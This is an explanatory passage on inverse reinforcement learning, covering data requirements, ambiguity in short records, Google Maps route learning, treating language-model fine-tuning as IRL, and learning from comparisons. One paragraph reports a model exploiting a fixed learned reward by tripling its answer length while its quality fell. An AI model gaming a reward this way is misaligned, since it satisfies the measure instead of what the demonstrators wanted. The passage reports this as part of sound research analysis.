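If an expert always takes the same action in a given state, one visit to that state is enough to show what she does there. In the analysis by Lazzati and colleagues, the number of demonstrations needed therefore depends mainly on the rarest state she visits. If that state comes up in one demonstration in a thousand, the learner needs about 3,000 demonstrations to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

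Learning where actions lead takes more data. Halving the error in the estimated reward sets takes about four times as many records, and doubling the length of each episode takes about 16 times as many in the worst case. These figures come from an upper bound, and Lazzati and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm would need fewer records.

*Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2024) also proves that a moderate amount of fixed data can be enough. Its bound on the data needed rises when the behaviour to be evaluated often leads to states that are rare in the data. In its set-up, one person's behaviour can determine which states appear, while an expert supplies the right action in each. For example, a driving instructor could say what she would do in her pupils' skids without having skidded herself. Lazzati and colleagues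 object that Zhao and colleagues still aim for rewards that make the expert optimal in every state, and that the learner can't recover those rewards exactly from data with gaps.

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli prove in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) that estimating the whole feasible set can take a number of expert samples proportional to the number of states, even if the rewards and dynamics are weighted sums of known features. This dependence comes from having to estimate the expert's policy, so a learner that already knows the policy can avoid it.

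Their alternative scores one proposed reward at a time by how much less the expert earns under it than the best possible policy would, the same loss that Kim and colleagues limit for each imperfect demonstrator. A score of zero means the reward explains the expert's behaviour perfectly. The amount of data needed no longer has to grow with the number of states, but the score can't make up for missing coverage. In their example, a woman can choose a muffin, a cake or a bad vegetable soup, and always takes the muffin.

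| Reward | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | 0 |
| Nearly right | 0.99 | 1 | −1 | 0.01 |
| Badly wrong | 0.99 | −1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The last two rewards get the same score, although one of them gives a high value to the soup she hates. Watching her eat more muffins would not help us tell them apart.

### Long plans and short snapshots

Many online services have brief records of a large number of people, while long records of one person's whole life are rare. Suppose 30% of a website's users are studying on any given night. The same 30% might study every night while the others never do, or every user might have a 30% chance of studying each night, independent of other nights. A log of one night looks the same in both cases. If the learner follows the same people for two nights, it will find 30% studying on both nights in the first case, but only 9%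 in the second.

In economics, panel data follow the same people over time, while repeated cross-sections cover different people at each date. Steinhardt and Evans explain that people in a cross-section may be doing different things because they have different plans or because they are at different stages of the same plan. Information such as age can help separate these explanations, but it may not be enough.

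Their example of a woman who does dull work for 99 days before reaching an important goal on day 100 shows how easily a short record can leave out the goal. Of the 71 possible records of 30 consecutive days, only one includes day 100. The other 70 show only dull work.

Even a complete record can favour the wrong explanation. Suppose a person does dull tasks for 99 days because they serve a goal, then does something different on day 100. One model assumes that she enjoys dull tasks and gives her a 99% chance of doing one each day. It assigns only 1% to what she does on day 100, so the whole record has probability 0.99⁹⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.0037. Another model includes her goal but is vague about how the tasks serve it, and gives each of her 100 actions a probability of 94%. Under this model the record has probability 0.94¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0021. The record therefore favours the wrong model by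 a factor of 1.8, and records of ten such people would favour it by a factor of about 360. The model with the goal would have to give each action a probability of about 94.6% to match the wrong model.

If a learner wrongly infers that she enjoys dull work, it will predict that she would turn down a shortcut to the goal.

One objection is that a real record contains more detail, which a model with the right goal should predict better. For example, a student who wants to pass an exam will spend time on practice papers and skip interesting chapters that aren't on the syllabus. Steinhardt and Evans find this reasonable, but note that in language modelling, models that predicted each word from the words just before it did better than models built around grammatical structure, although linguistic theory favoured the structure. They suggest giving extra weight to the predictions most closely tied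 to the reward. In this example that means day 100, but to find such days in general, a learner already needs some idea of what the goal might be.

### Route choice in Google Maps

Navigation apps avoid much of this difficulty because drivers enter their destinations. Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, used 110 million routes for training and 10 million for validation, on a road network with 200 million states. They describe their work as the largest published study of IRL in a real-world setting.

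The baseline combined predicted travel time with hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. Worldwide, it matched the driver's whole route 42.8% of the time, compared with 49.6% for the learned reward, a relative gain of about 16%. In tests in a smaller set of cities, the gain for mopeds and other two-wheelers was about 24%.

Learning a reward also had a practical advantage over learning a policy, because Google can calculate the reward of each road segment once and then use a fast search to find the best route to any destination. A policy would have to specify a turn for every combination of position and destination.

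GPS records of driving meet the first requirement of IRL, recorded actions, quite well, because a change from one road segment to the next shows which turn the driver took. Barnes and colleagues removed trips with poor GPS signals.

The assumption that drivers' routes reveal their preferences is less secure. Barnes and colleagues removed trips with loops and unusually long trips, which probably excludes many mistaken routes but also some trips taken for pleasure. All the trips come from people using the app's navigation mode, so some drivers may have followed a suggested route because they trusted the app. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their model will learn some rewards that don't reflect users' true preferences.

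Their best model assumes that a driver weighs all routes over the next ten steps and considers only the best route after that. This differs from the short-sightedness described earlier because the driver still considers the whole journey. The table shows how often each model, using the same type of reward function, found the exact route in nine test cities.

| How the model assumes drivers choose | Car routes matched exactly |
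|---|---|
| Always the best route | 46.8% |
| Boltzmann choice at each turn | 49.9% |
| Maximum entropy over all routes | 50.1% |
| All routes for ten steps, then the best one | 50.3% |

Allowing for random choice helped, but the form of randomness made little difference. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan in this mixed way. A gain of 0.2 percentage points is weak evidence for that, especially as they used a loose threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.122). The model's clearer benefit was training 70% faster than maximum entropy.

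The third requirement is a known environment that matches the one where the reward is used. Google knows the road network and uses the reward on the same roads, but its map contains errors that the learned reward partly corrects. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, which is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the model learned a large bonus for it. This improves the suggested routes, but the bonus reflects the map error rather than a preference for the road. If someone corrected the map and kept the bonus, the reward for the road would be too high. A value learned for one road segment also can't transfer to a new road, and models trained in one region predicted routes less well in others.

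### Written answers as demonstrations

Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token is an action and the text so far is the state, a written answer is a complete action trace. The dynamics are known exactly, because each action adds a token to the end of the text. Developers commonly fine-tune a model on such answers by making the demonstrated tokens more probable, which is behavioural cloning.

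Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Imitation* that this fine-tuning is also a special case of inverse soft-Q learning, an IRL method, if the rewards are not discounted. Each token's reward is then the logarithm of its probability, up to potential shaping. The total reward for a whole answer is the logarithm of the answer's probability plus a constant that depends only on the question.

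This kind of reward can fit any policy perfectly, so the proof doesn't show that the model has learned what the writers wanted. If 60% of writers give a popular wrong answer and 40% give the right one, the wrong answer's reward is higher by log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41.

The raw reward also favours short answers, since every extra token adds a negative number. If each token has probability 0.5, an answer of 10 tokens gets −6.9 and one of 20 tokens gets −13.9. Li and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the log-probability that the model gave each token halfway through fine-tuning. They fine-tuned four models on 100,000 demonstrations, then trained them further with the corrected reward. An AI judge preferred the answers of the further-trained models to those of the fine-tuned models in 55% to 67% of comparisons, depending on the model and the test. When the further training used the uncorrected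 reward, the range was 40% to 51%.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a 2026 overview, makes a broader case for IRL, arguing that fine-tuning is fragile in the same way as behavioural cloning and that a model generalises better if it learns the expert's reward. For a similar reason, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) infer rewards for steps of reasoning in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

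In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) tested how much a learned reward adds. They described each answer by eight features, including its length and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a classifier to tell the demonstrations from the model's own answers, and gave an answer more reward the more it resembled a demonstration. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred the trained model to the original one, excluding ties.

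| Training | 500 demonstrations | 4,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 57.9% | 79.0% |
| Learned reward only | 64.6% | 72.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then learned reward | 65.5% | 85.8% |

The learned reward helped most when demonstrations were scarce or when it was used after fine-tuning. With 4,000 demonstrations, fine-tuning alone beat the learned reward alone. It is unclear how much the model gained from inferring a reward rather than using an obvious one. After fine-tuning, maximising the helpfulness and harmlessness scores did worse than the learned reward for this model (73.8%), but better for a second model (75.9% against 61.8%).

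The experiment also shows that a learned reward can fail outside the range the data covers. The demonstrations averaged 532 tokens, and the classifier had learned to rate longer answers as more like the demonstrations. When Wiliński and colleagues kept this reward fixed during the training that followed fine-tuning, the model's answers grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens and its score fell to 58.1%. Refitting the classifier as the model changed kept answers near 648 tokens and gave the 85.8% in the table. This works well for training, but a reward that must keep being refitted is not a stable description of what the demonstrators wanted.

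Text only partly meets the requirements of IRL. A finished answer doesn't show which sentences the writer deleted or whether she wrote the ending first. The dynamics are known for the text itself but not for its effect on a reader.

Human writers also differ in knowledge and skill. Language models wrote all of Wiliński and colleagues' demonstrations and some of those used by Li and colleagues, and the language-model test by Kim and colleagues used simulated demonstrators, so none of these experiments tests how well the methods handle such differences. A method that estimates each person's skill could help, but it would require a record of who wrote each demonstration.

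### Comparisons instead of demonstrations

A person who can't write a good answer may still recognise one. Developers therefore often show people two answers, ask which is better, and fit a reward to the choices. They usually use the same model that T-REX applies to ranked demonstrations. In this model, the probability that a person prefers an answer rises with its reward. *Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) notes that language models trained this way often outperform those fine-tuned only on demonstrations.

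Comparisons can also cover situations missing from the demonstrations. Researchers could ask the woman who always eats muffins to choose between the cake and the soup, and her answer would rule out the badly wrong reward in the earlier table. Drivers could compare two recordings of a skid without having to skid themselves.

The learner still needs a model of human error. Suppose an evaluator compares a short, accurate answer with a long, inaccurate one. The accurate answer is worth 1 more to her, but the long answer's length sways her as much as an extra reward of 2 would. With β = 1, she picks the inaccurate answer 73% of the time. A learner that allows only for random mistakes infers that the inaccurate answer is worth 1 more to her.

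Some errors are easy to correct because everyone agrees that they are errors. The order in which two answers appear shouldn't matter, for example, so Wiliński and colleagues showed their AI judge each pair in both orders and counted the pair as a tie if the verdict changed. Correcting for the effect of length is harder. Comparing answers of equal length would show that the evaluator values accuracy, but not whether she was wrong to be impressed by length, since someone who really wants longer answers could make the same choices.
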